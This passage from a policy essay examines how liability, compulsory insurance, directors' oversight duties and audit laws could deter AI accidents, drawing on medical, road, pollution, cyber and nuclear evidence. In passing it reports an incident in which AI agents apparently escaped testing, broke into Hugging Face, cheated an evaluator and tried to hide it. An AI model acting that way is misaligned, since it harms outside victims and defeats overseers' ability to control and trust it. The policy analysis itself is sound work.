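Other research suggests that liability can encourage innovation. A 1993 study described by Galasso and Luo found that large American companies with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research relative to their size. Galasso and Luo's own earlier work found that medical device patents fell in states that reduced doctors' liability, perhaps because doctors had less reason to want safer devices.

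Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. They compared each company's applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for new products in categories where it faced a major group of lawsuits with those in categories where it didn't. During the lawsuits, which lasted about seven years on average, the company's chance of submitting an application in the affected category fell by about 40%, from 37% to about 22% in a typical year.

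The decline in new devices did not spread to the company's other products, and it ended within about two years of the end of the lawsuits. Companies may have deliberately held back new designs, because a safer design could help a claimant show that the old one was defective. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones, with a smaller share of reports involving deaths or injuries. Liability therefore seems to have delayed new products but made them safer.

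The study has not been peer reviewed. A company's troubles with a product might also lead both to lawsuits and to fewer new versions. When Galasso and Luo compared only very similar products within the same company, the estimated decline was half as large and only marginally significant. However, they found results similar to their original ones using two government policy changes that affected the likelihood of lawsuits, which makes it harder to attribute the whole decline to problems with the product.

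### What applies to AI

The table brings together the main results.

| Study | Change in liability | Comparison | Result | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zabinski and Black | Five states cap damages for pain and suffering | Control states | More preventable non-fatal harm in hospitals | Only five states, which chose to adopt caps |
| Frakes and Gruber | Service members can't sue over military care | Family members and civilian hospitals | 5% less inpatient spending; no measurable harm | Military doctors face little personal risk from any patient |
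| Mello and colleagues | Higher or lower malpractice risk, across many studies | Varies by study | Mostly no significant link with better care | Can't show the effect of having no liability |
| Cohen and Dehejia | No-fault laws limit suits between drivers | States with compulsory insurance and ordinary lawsuits | About 6% more road deaths | Not significant in the four years around the change |
| Helland and Tabarrok | Makers of older small planes gain protection | Younger planes | About 11% fewer accidents | Can't measure how makers design new planes |
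| Galasso and Luo (implants) | Lawsuits reach suppliers of materials | Other medical devices | 36% fewer implant patents | One episode; patents don't measure safety |
| Galasso and Luo (devices) | Device makers face major lawsuits | Products without such lawsuits | About 40% fewer new products for a time; later ones safer | Troubled products may differ in other ways |

How far these results apply to AI depends largely on how often accidents happen. More than 40,000 people died on American roads in each year that Cohen and Dehejia studied, and small planes had 1,778 accidents in 1993, so drivers, insurers and courts had a steady supply of cases to learn from. Bad medical or legal advice from chatbots may become common enough for liability to work in a similar way. Escapes by AI agents are rarer, and each may involve a new model and a new method.

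Victims also have to discover what harmed them. A plane crash leaves wreckage for investigators, and before the 1994 law about a third of small-plane accidents led to litigation. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let some medical device manufacturers send reports of harm to a database that the public couldn't see, which received 5.8 million reports. In the medical device study, lawsuits became more likely as public reports increased, but additional hidden reports had no such effect. If AI developers can keep incidents private, the same liability rule will probably deter them less, even when the harm is just as common.

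A liability rule is also weaker when the company responsible can't pay. After the implant maker Vitek went bankrupt, patients sued its supplier DuPont, which had little control over the danger, and this led to fewer implants. For ordinary injuries, the largest AI developers have both the money to pay in full, as DuPont did, and control over the product, as Vitek did.

Companies also have to learn from lawsuits while the lessons are still useful. A medical device may stay on the market for many years, so a lesson learned after seven years of litigation can still improve it. Gomez and colleagues cite a pace of one major AI model every 110 days, which would mean about 23 new models in those seven years. A developer may learn sooner from documents uncovered in a lawsuit, or from the accident itself, but the final judgment would often concern a model it had retired long ago.

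Studies of frequent accidents do not measure how well liability deters an unprecedented catastrophe. Suppose each of five developers has a 1% chance per year of causing one, and a new liability rule would cut this to 0.5%. Researchers would need about 4,700 company-years under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With five developers, that would take more than 900 years per rule. The evidence from roads and hospitals could still apply to smaller accidents that might come first, but deterring those helps against a catastrophe only if the same precautions prevent both. Weil's proposal depends on this overlap.

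## Insurance and harms larger than the company can pay

A company is judgment-proof if it could cause more harm than it can pay for, and it has no financial reason to prevent the harm beyond what it can pay. The usual remedy is compulsory insurance, because a company that would go bankrupt after an accident can still pay a premium beforehand.

### A developer with $100 million

Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose release could cause a $500 million accident, owns only $100 million. Character Technologies reported assets of no more than that when it filed for bankruptcy. Without the precaution, the accident has a 4% chance of happening, so the company's expected payment is $4 million. The $5 million precaution lowers the chance to 1% and the expected payment to $1 million, so the company's total expected cost with the precaution is $6 million. The company therefore doesn't take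 the precaution, even though it would save society a net $10 million on average.

A company would need more than about $167 million for this precaution to be worthwhile, because three percent of that is $5 million. The poorer company is also too willing to release. It would earn $7 million and expect to pay $4 million, so it goes ahead with a release that a company facing the full cost would cancel.

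One complication is that precautions are slightly cheaper for a company near bankruptcy, because money it spends on safety is money it can no longer lose in court. Here the effect is worth only $50,000, and Trout notes that it matters less when the accident is less likely.

Now suppose the law requires the company to carry $500 million of insurance, and the insurer charges a premium equal to its expected loss. The table shows the company's total cost in millions of dollars.

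| Arrangement | No precaution | $5 million precaution | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 4 | 6 | No precaution |
| Premium depends on care | 20 | 10 | Precaution |
| Same $20 million premium either way | 20 | 25 | No precaution |

When the premium depends on care, the company faces the same costs as society. A flat premium gives it no reason to take the precaution, but still affects whether it releases the model. If the release would earn only $7 million, the company would cancel it with either kind of premium. With $30 million to earn, a company paying a flat premium would release the model without the precaution.

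An imperfect insurance price can still lead the company to take the precaution. The precaution reduces the expected loss by $15 million, and the company will take it if the premium falls by more than $5 million. If inspectors recognised the precaution half the time, the average discount would be $7.5 million, which is enough. If they recognised it a quarter of the time, the average discount would be $3.75 million, and the company would not take the precaution.

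### When insurance makes a company less careful

A company with $1 billion would take the precaution without insurance, because it could be made to pay for the whole accident. If it bought full cover at a flat price, it would have no financial reason to keep taking the precaution. This is moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. Insurers often limit it with a deductible, the first part of each loss, which the customer has to pay. In this example, preserving the incentive would take a deductible of more than $167 million, which only the richer company could afford.

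Whether insurance reduces harm depends on how the company would behave without it. Trout first asks how far an uninsured company falls short of proper care, whether because of limited assets, competition or overconfidence. Insurance could correct at most that shortfall. He then weighs the moral hazard that insurance creates against the insurer's efforts to control it, such as inspections, policy conditions and risk-based premiums. Insurance reduces harm only if those efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

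Trout expects insurance to help least with small, frequent accidents that hurt customers, because customers already put some pressure on the seller. He sees the most room for improvement in rare, very large accidents that hurt outsiders. One of his examples, published seven months before the attack on Hugging Face, is a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

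### Oil wells, fuel tanks and factories

The best evidence on judgment-proof companies comes from pollution. In the early 2000s, Texas began requiring nearly all oil and gas producers to post a bond, a guarantee that pays for cleaning up wells if the producer doesn't. Standard bonds ranged from $25,000 to $250,000, depending on the number of wells. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) found that after the change, small producers' environmental records improved substantially and they produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. Some small producers had apparently stayed in business only because they could leave cleanup costs to others.

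Many American states paid for leaks from underground fuel tanks through public funds, which charged owners much the same whatever the condition of their tanks. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, studied Michigan's switch from such a fund to private insurance. Insurers charged more for old tanks, which gave owners a reason to close or replace them. The study estimates that leaks fell by more than 20%, which meant over 3,000 fewer leaks in eight years and savings of more than $400 million. A companion article by Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther explains that other policies did less because small owners could escape fines by going bankrupt and regulators had too few inspectors to check every tank.

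A large company can also limit what victims collect by putting a dangerous activity in a subsidiary. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to charge parent companies for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, estimate that the affected subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9%, mainly because they invested less in pollution controls. A wealthy AI developer could similarly train its most dangerous models in a subsidiary with few assets. A law requiring insurance would have to account for this, for example by making the parent company responsible too.

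Insurance doesn't always reduce harm. Trout cites research finding that insurance for small, frequent pollution sometimes increased it, while insurance for large spills and leaking tanks reduced them. Cohen and Dehejia found more road deaths where more drivers had insurance, but another study that Trout cites found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. Those drivers had volunteered and were already safer, so monitoring might help reluctant drivers less.

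These studies concern accidents that happen often enough for an insurer to learn what causes them. Old steel tanks leak more than new ones, and an inspector can see which kind an owner has, but nobody has a comparably reliable test of which AI model will escape.

### Can the largest developers pay?

Trout tested whether AI developers are judgment-proof by imagining a $20 billion liability, about the most he thinks commercial insurers would cover for one company. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, because each had hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets. He thought several start-ups would go bankrupt, and was unsure whether OpenAI and Anthropic could persuade investors to rescue them.

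His figures are from mid-2025, and at least one of those doubts is now out of date. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had enough cash and short-term investments to pay a $20 billion judgment more than six times over, although its spending commitments mean a large judgment would still strain its finances.

A company that can pay $20 billion may still be judgment-proof against a larger disaster. No developer could pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe out of its cash, and its shares would be worth much less after it caused one. Insurers couldn't cover the rest either. According to Trout, all American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in financial reserves, which also have to cover hurricanes, fires and car crashes.

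Trout had expected limited assets to be the main problem and was surprised to conclude that other distortions matter more. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave much the same if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident, because both men believe they are in a race with enormous stakes. This is an intuition about two people, but if the prospect of losing $20 billion wouldn't make a developer more careful, a somewhat lower insurance premium probably wouldn't either.

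### What insurers now sell and exclude

Most AI developers and their customers rely on ordinary business insurance. Technology errors-and-omissions insurance may pay when a faulty product costs a customer money. General liability insurance may pay for bodily injury or property damage, and a few cyber policies may pay if an AI system opens a security hole. Few of these policies mention AI, but Trout reports that brokers expected them to cover most of the AI losses seen by 2025, such as false answers and copyright claims, partly because courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour.

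Insurers have begun to remove this ambiguity by asking state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. By April 2026 regulators had approved more than 80% of these requests, according to a report in The Information cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). The share of policies with an exclusion could be much lower. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even in a product that merely contains it, according to the newsletter article *The coverage gap*. AIG also asked permission to exclude AI claims but told a regulator that it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions immediately.

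The same article gives an example of the claims that worry them. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI summary in its search results included a false statement that the state's attorney general had sued the company.

Other insurers see a business opportunity. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, lists Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and his own employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, among the start-ups that help insurers price AI risk or offer dedicated cover. Their typical customer is a business that wants reassurance before it buys a new AI product. This market therefore mostly concerns harm to customers, where insurance has the least to correct under Trout's framework.

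Catastrophes remain largely uninsured. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and critical infrastructure failure, and that they cap the payment for any single claim.

Little is publicly known about AI developers' own insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of its sources put the amount much lower. Trout writes that OpenAI and Anthropic can't buy enough insurance even for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they already face. According to IBTimes Australia, Anthropic's registration statement warns investors about a catastrophic AI incident that the company could not insure against. The people such an incident would injure have no say in that risk.

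### A narrow mandate

Because insurers avoid the largest risks, Trout wants the law to require developers to carry cover for those risks. His mandate would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and only to named catastrophic risks, including biological attacks and infrastructure failure. Each developer would need a minimum of about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer. It couldn't use a captive insurer, which is owned by the company it insures, because a captive would have little independence.

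Trout contrasts this with a broad mandate that would require thousands of businesses to carry perhaps $100 million of cover each. He expects such a law to achieve little. Insurers would compete for these customers on price, exclude catastrophes where the law allowed it, and study the risk only after claims came in. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives.

Under the narrow version, developers would have difficulty finding an insurer. People in the industry told Trout that a few companies might sell up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic cover, at 6% to 10% of the insured amount per year. He expects no offers above $500 million. If anyone sold $2 billion of cover at those rates, it would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which the largest developers could easily afford.

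Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government could make insurance companies form a joint pool. Either would employ specialists and cover nearly the whole industry, so it would benefit from any safety research it paid for. A competing insurer has less reason to pay for such research, because rivals can use the results.

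The insurer's strongest tool would be its right to refuse cover. If developers couldn't legally operate without a policy, an insurer outside the company could stop it from operating by refusing one. That possibility could influence even a developer that didn't care about the premium. But a mutual insurer with only a handful of members would depend on them for money and expertise, and they might all prefer lenient conditions. Negligence rules could also encourage leniency, because courts often compare a company with its industry, and an insurer that covers the whole industry can save money by keeping the common standard low. Trout favours strict liability partly for this reason.

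Compulsory insurance could create business for Trout's employer, although the mutual he prefers might leave commercial insurers with less to sell. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, also supports compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer would lose its own money if it misjudged a developer's risk, whereas an auditor chosen by the developer would have a conflict of interest.

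### The warning from cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz, who teaches insurance law, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, think that insurers will do little to make AI safer. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), they point out that the American government once hoped cyber insurance would improve companies' security. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market. Insurers were supposed to learn from claims which security measures worked and offer discounts to companies that used them.

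The market grew, but insurers offered few of the discounts. They had poor data because companies hid many attacks, and old data became less useful as attackers changed their methods. A surge of ransomware (attacks that lock a victim's files until it pays) surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Insurers also had trouble judging a customer's security. Most relied on long questionnaires, which could show that a company used encryption but not whether it used it properly. They set premiums largely by revenue and industry. This is close to the flat premium in the example, since a company that improved its security would pay about the same as before.

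Some insurers have reduced their customers' liability without reducing the danger. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that the lawyers insurers provide after a cyberattack sometimes stop investigators from recording which safeguards were missing, because victims could use the record in court. The company may then never learn how to prevent the next attack. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, such secrecy could also keep other developers from learning how to prevent a similar one.

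Trout answers that cyber insurers have improved. Some now scan customers' systems continuously, and insurers have agreed on a few basic requirements, such as a second proof of identity at login. He adds that even a crude premium rises with the size of a business, so it can discourage a developer from running too many dangerous systems. The example supports this point, because the flat $20 million premium stopped the $7 million release.

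The record of cyber insurance is strong evidence that an ordinary, competitive market won't make AI developers careful. It is weaker evidence against Trout's narrow mandate, because cyber insurers chose their customers, competed with one another and excluded many catastrophes. But experts don't agree on how to make AI systems safe, which is the hardest problem Schwarcz and Wolff identify, and Trout's plan doesn't solve it. Even a specialised insurer that inspected a developer every week might not know what to require. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require incident reports, audits and tests now, though they expect insurers to manage some AI risks well, such as crashes of self-driving cars, which are visible and common enough to measure.

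### The nuclear scheme

Trout's main precedent is nuclear power. In the 1950s American utilities were reluctant to build reactors because they couldn't buy affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 and extended it in 2024 for another 40 years. The Act directs claims to the reactor's operator, even when a supplier may have been at fault. After a serious release of radiation, the operator gives up most of its defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

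| Part of the loss | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | The operator's insurer | $500 million |
| Second layer | The operators of all large American reactors | Up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a surcharge of up to 5% |
| Anything above the cap | Nobody automatically; Congress decides what to do | No fixed amount |

With about 95 reactors, the first two layers provide roughly $16 billion, which is also the limit on liability. Operators pay the second layer only after an accident has used up the first. They pay at most about $25 million per reactor per year, so victims could wait almost seven years for the full sum. In 1957 the government promised up to $500 million per accident. The industry's shared payments later replaced that promise for large reactors, but Congress has committed to considering further compensation if the damage from a disaster exceeds the cap.

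American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the first layer, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Its ratings tend to agree with those of the federal regulator, according to Trout. He also cites a 1981 study in which the pool's premiums implied one serious accident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. A leading government report had estimated one in every 20,000 years, and later experience was closer to the insurers' figure. This shows that insurers can price a rare danger sensibly with little data, although reactors of a known design are much easier to study than a new AI model.

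The second layer gives operators a reason to watch one another, because each would have to pay for an accident at another operator's plant. It does less to punish the operator that caused the accident, which pays the same amount per reactor as a careful one. However, that operator would probably lose a very expensive plant, and the regulator could close its other plants. By contrast, an AI developer whose agents attacked somebody else's computers would still have its own data centres.

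*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar scheme for AI, in which only the developer would be liable, its liability would be strict and capped, and it would have to carry insurance to cover it. Five developers could match the nuclear industry's $16 billion if each pledged $3.2 billion, which is less than 3% of the cash and investments that Anthropic held in September. Raising the money would be easier than finding independent contributors, because each of the five would compete with the others and could itself cause the accident.

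### Is the cap a subsidy?

A cap on liability doesn't reduce the harm from an accident, as *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out about the nuclear scheme. The victims, or the taxpayers who compensate them, still bear the loss above the cap.

Whether the scheme subsidises the company depends on how much the company could otherwise have paid. Suppose an accident causes $100 billion in damage and the scheme caps compensation at $16 billion. If the company owns $10 billion, victims would collect at most $10 billion without the scheme, so the shared fund gives them $6 billion more. If the company owns $130 billion, it could have paid for all the damage, so the cap deprives victims of $84 billion. If such an accident has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the cap would be worth an average of $84 million a year to the richer company.

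A cap as low as the nuclear one would therefore greatly benefit the biggest AI developers. Trout wants a cap well above what the company could pay, and mentions $200 billion as a level beyond which more liability would probably make developers scale back their work rather than take more care. He treats this as a reason not to set the cap higher. But if an activity remains very dangerous even with every known precaution, less of it may be better for society.

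The case for capping liability is that insurers won't sell unlimited cover, and a company that can't buy compulsory insurance can't operate. Geistfeld's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) similarly warns that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect if lawmakers ignore its effect on insurance. A government that wants the technology might reasonably accept part of the risk. Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) questions whether public money should support private AI development in this way, because the public benefits are less clear than those of vaccines or renewable energy.

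Trout suggests that the government could also charge for its support by insuring the losses that private insurers won't cover and collecting a premium based on each developer's risk. Developers would then pay for the risk of losses above the cap before any accident happened, and could lower their premiums by reducing that risk. To set the premiums, officials would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never occurred, as juries would under Weil's plan for punitive damages, but officials could revise their estimate every year without waiting for a lawsuit.

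## Audits, legal defences and directors' duties

Boards and liability rules affect each other. A warning in a board's papers can help a victim prove that the company was careless, and directors who never ask for such warnings can face a lawsuit from shareholders. Several lawmakers have also proposed making companies harder to sue if they pass an outside audit.

### Ice cream and the duty of oversight

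Anthropic and OpenAI's operating business are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law determines the duties their directors owe them. Since a 1996 case about a health care company called Caremark, those duties have included oversight. Directors breach this duty if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting serious risks to them, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its reports.

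Such suits almost always failed until 2019, when Delaware's Supreme Court let one proceed in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products containing listeria, a dangerous bacterium, and three people died. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its staff. A shareholder sued the directors, alleging that managers had received reports of contamination for years, while the board's minutes showed no sign that directors had heard about them. The board had no food safety committee, set aside no regular time to discuss food safety and didn't require managers to report on it.

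The directors argued that Blue Bell had safety manuals and that government inspectors visited its plants. The court said this showed only what managers had done. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to make their own effort to oversee it. An AI developer's directors could fail the same test if nobody was required to tell them when agents escaped, even if the company had monitoring software and an incident procedure.

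### What Boeing's board lacked

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing's shareholders sued its directors, and in September 2021 Delaware judge Morgan Zurn let the main claims go ahead without deciding whether the allegations were true.

According to those allegations, no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for aeroplane safety, and the audit committee dealt mostly with financial risk. The board did not regularly discuss safety, had no rule about what managers had to report, and had no process for passing employees' safety complaints to the directors. After the first crash, the board treated it largely as a publicity and sales problem, and it did not consider grounding the aircraft until the second crash.

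Boeing and the shareholders settled for $237.5 million two months after the ruling. The directors' insurers paid the full amount, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing. The money went to Boeing because the claim was that the directors had harmed the company, and the passengers' families had to rely on separate claims. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety experience and to appoint an ombudsperson for staff who do safety work.

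It is hard to tell whether the lawsuit made Boeing's aircraft safer. The board had already created a safety committee in August 2019, long before the ruling. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing. The safety committee and a more expert board didn't prevent that accident, though one accident doesn't prove that the reforms were useless.

### Why shareholders rarely win

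The judge in the Caremark case called a claim that directors failed to oversee their company "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a claimant. Shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty, and not just carelessness. Because the claim belongs to the company, shareholders normally also have to explain why its board can't be trusted to decide whether to sue.

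Shareholders who sue directors need evidence for their claims before the parties exchange documents. Delaware allows shareholders with a proper purpose to inspect a company's records, and Boeing's shareholders obtained more than 600,000 pages that way. In 2025 the state limited most inspections to formal papers such as minutes and the materials directors received. This will make it harder for future claimants to learn what managers wrote to one another.

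Courts also distinguish breaking the law from taking a bad business risk. Hackers used software from SolarWinds to reach thousands of its customers, and shareholders alleged that the company's full board had received no report on cybersecurity for over two years. A Delaware court dismissed their suit in 2022, partly because they had not shown that the company broke any law. Directors of an AI developer could use the same defence after an escape. New state safety laws weaken that defence, because a developer that breaks them is no longer just taking a business risk.

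Outsiders can't bring these suits. Hugging Face, as a victim of the break-in, couldn't sue OpenAI's directors on this ground, and shareholders could recover only what the break-in cost OpenAI. A suit would therefore be worth very little if an accident badly hurt strangers but barely hurt the developer.

Under Delaware law, only shareholders can enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests. They need to own at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less. At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares, which many pension funds could easily afford. OpenAI Group is not listed, and 2% of it was worth about $10 billion when it restructured, so only a few very large investors could sue.

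Even then, a court would accept the balance the directors struck if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that a person of sound judgement could make. The public benefit form therefore mainly protects directors who want to spend money on safety, and does much less to make other directors spend it. All of them still have the ordinary duty of oversight. A shareholder could plausibly argue that avoiding public harm is "mission critical" for a company whose charter promises to avoid it, though that argument is largely untested.

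### Warnings in writing

If a safety researcher warns the board in writing that AI agents could escape from a test, and agents later do escape, the victims' lawyers can use the warning to show that the company knew of the danger. Whether this legal risk makes the company safer depends on how easily it can avoid having such warnings put in writing.

In the earlier invented example, a release has a 4% chance of causing $500 million of harm, and reasonable care means taking a $5 million precaution. Suppose victims would win one time in five if nobody at the company had written the danger down, and nearly always if somebody had. Once a written warning exists, doing nothing would cost the company almost $20 million in expected damages, so it takes the precaution. Without a written warning, doing nothing would cost only $4 million, less than the precaution, so a cynical manager would discourage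 people from writing warnings. If computer logs and former employees raised the victims' chances to one in two even without a written warning, doing nothing would cost $10 million, and the company would do better to record the danger and deal with it.

The duty of oversight gives directors a reason to want a written record. Blue Bell's nearly empty minutes counted against its board, because a court can infer that a discussion missing from the minutes never took place. However, a director who receives a warning and ignores it may be in a worse position than one who never saw it. She is safest if she reads the warning, responds to it and records her reasons.

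Under the kind of review that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, a reasonable decision "is defended by its record", while someone who ignored a warning without giving a written reason has no such defence. A jury may struggle to be so fair after a disaster. American evidence rules already help a little, since a victim generally can't use a company's later repairs to prove it was careless, but they don't protect what the company wrote before the accident.

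Companies can also try to keep documents out of court by involving lawyers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's briefing for developers, warns that audit findings may become evidence in lawsuits and advises companies to review the role of legal privilege. This privilege protects confidential communications with lawyers about legal advice, but not the underlying facts. An engineer who saw agents on the internet still has to say so under oath, even if she first reported it to a lawyer.

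Retention duties make it harder to destroy records. In Illinois, a large developer will have to keep the full report of each compulsory audit for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. In California, registered auditors will have to keep their reports and the supporting documents for at least ten years, which could matter a good deal because many lawsuits take years to start. However, neither rule requires anyone to write candid memos.

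Whistleblower protections help expose problems that nobody put in writing. Illinois's new law bars developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from disclosing violations, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous way to report concerns internally (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law defines these employees as only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it might not cover an ordinary engineer who happened to notice an escaped AI agent. The state also amended its general Whistleblower Act to prohibit retaliation for good-faith disclosures of violations (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), which may protect more people.

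### The audit that Illinois will require

Illinois is the first American state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and covers companies that have over $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Under the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the auditor will still want to be hired again the next year, and only a handful of developers will be buying these audits. Experience with research ethics boards suggests that a company in a hurry may look for an undemanding reviewer.

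Auditors may see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require them to read it on site and can restrict their notes and copies. These limits are a sensible precaution against theft, but an auditor who can't take notes will have trouble checking one document against another.

The developer receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations, but if the report reveals a violation, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic earns $3 million in less than half an hour, so public embarrassment may be a larger penalty than the fine.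 Victims can't sue under the act, but they could use a published report to identify which documents to request in an ordinary negligence case.

The main limit is that the auditor examines whether the developer did what the law and its own safety framework require, and each developer writes that framework itself, on topics the law lists. A company that promised little could pass while its models remained dangerous. The auditor must also assess internal controls, including whether senior staff have real power to carry out the framework. An auditor assessing those controls might have noticed that OpenAI's alert of June 2026 reached nobody with a clear duty to stop the test.

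It is less certain that OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under this law. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. The act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in property damage. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. OpenAI could dispute whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If it did, the company would have had to report it within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that a reportable incident had occurred.

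### Registered auditors, a White House accord and embedded evaluators

California has regulated AI auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire them. AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Cooley points out that California's main law on frontier developers, like New York's, doesn't require an independent audit.

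CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from checking their own work or taking a client with whom they have a compromising financial tie. Auditors give their report to the audited company, which doesn't have to publish it, send it to the state or act on it. The report must disclose what the auditor couldn't examine, which would make it harder for a company to present a narrow audit as a thorough one. An earlier version banned auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the legislature weakened this rule, and the final law only stops individuals from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit.

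The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. At a Senate hearing the next day, Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that companies could choose to stop being "morally bound", Krishnan reported. A signatory that broke its promise might still face embarrassment, or a lawsuit if it had misled customers or investors about its audits.

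In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Such evaluators could notice an escape while it was happening, which a yearly auditor almost certainly couldn't. But Rosenbacke and colleagues write that outsiders at most developers can ask, warn or publish, and cannot stop anything. It would help if evaluators could take urgent warnings straight to a committee that can halt a release, such as OpenAI's.

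The table compares the four arrangements as they stood at the start of December 2026.

| Arrangement | Who selects and pays | What the auditor sees | Who receives the findings | Must anyone act? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | All material reasonably needed, under security limits | The developer; officials and the public get redacted copies | Not on recommendations; violations can lead to penalties | Law signed; audits start in 2028 |
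| California AB 1405 | Left to the parties | What the client provides; the report must disclose gaps | The audited company | No | Law signed; register due by 2029 |
| White House accord | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No legal duty | Voluntary promise |
| Embedded evaluators | The company admits them; payment unclear | Access like an employee's | Unclear | No | Promised in September 2026 |

Neither state's audit rules have taken effect, so there are no results to judge. The two voluntary promises could lead to audits sooner, but the companies can define and change the terms.

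### Dean Ball's bargain

The laws and promises above offer a developer little legal reward for a good audit. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes such a reward. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to take part would gain protection from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. This is a safe harbour, a rule that reduces or removes liability for a company that meets stated conditions.

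Ball, a policy researcher, thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly to AI. Private bodies could compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, and one body's poor approach would not bind the whole industry. He would certify companies instead of individual models, because developers update their models constantly and much of the danger comes from how they handle models before release. A certifying body could also pass safety findings between rival developers, who might breach competition law if they shared them directly.

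Under Ball's safe harbour, if a criminal used a certified developer's model to attack a power company, the company couldn't sue the developer in tort for the misuse. The harbour wouldn't clearly cover the Hugging Face break-in, in which no customer misused anything, and it leaves civil rights and consumer protection law in place. But misuse is a large part of the danger from capable models, and the criminal will often be impossible to find or unable to pay, so some victims would have nobody they could usefully sue.

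### How California's safe harbour shrank

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a version of the idea in California's legislature as SB 813. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the March 2025 version, which went much further than Ball's proposal. Certification of a model would have given its developer and the businesses that used it a complete defence to claims for personal injury and property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

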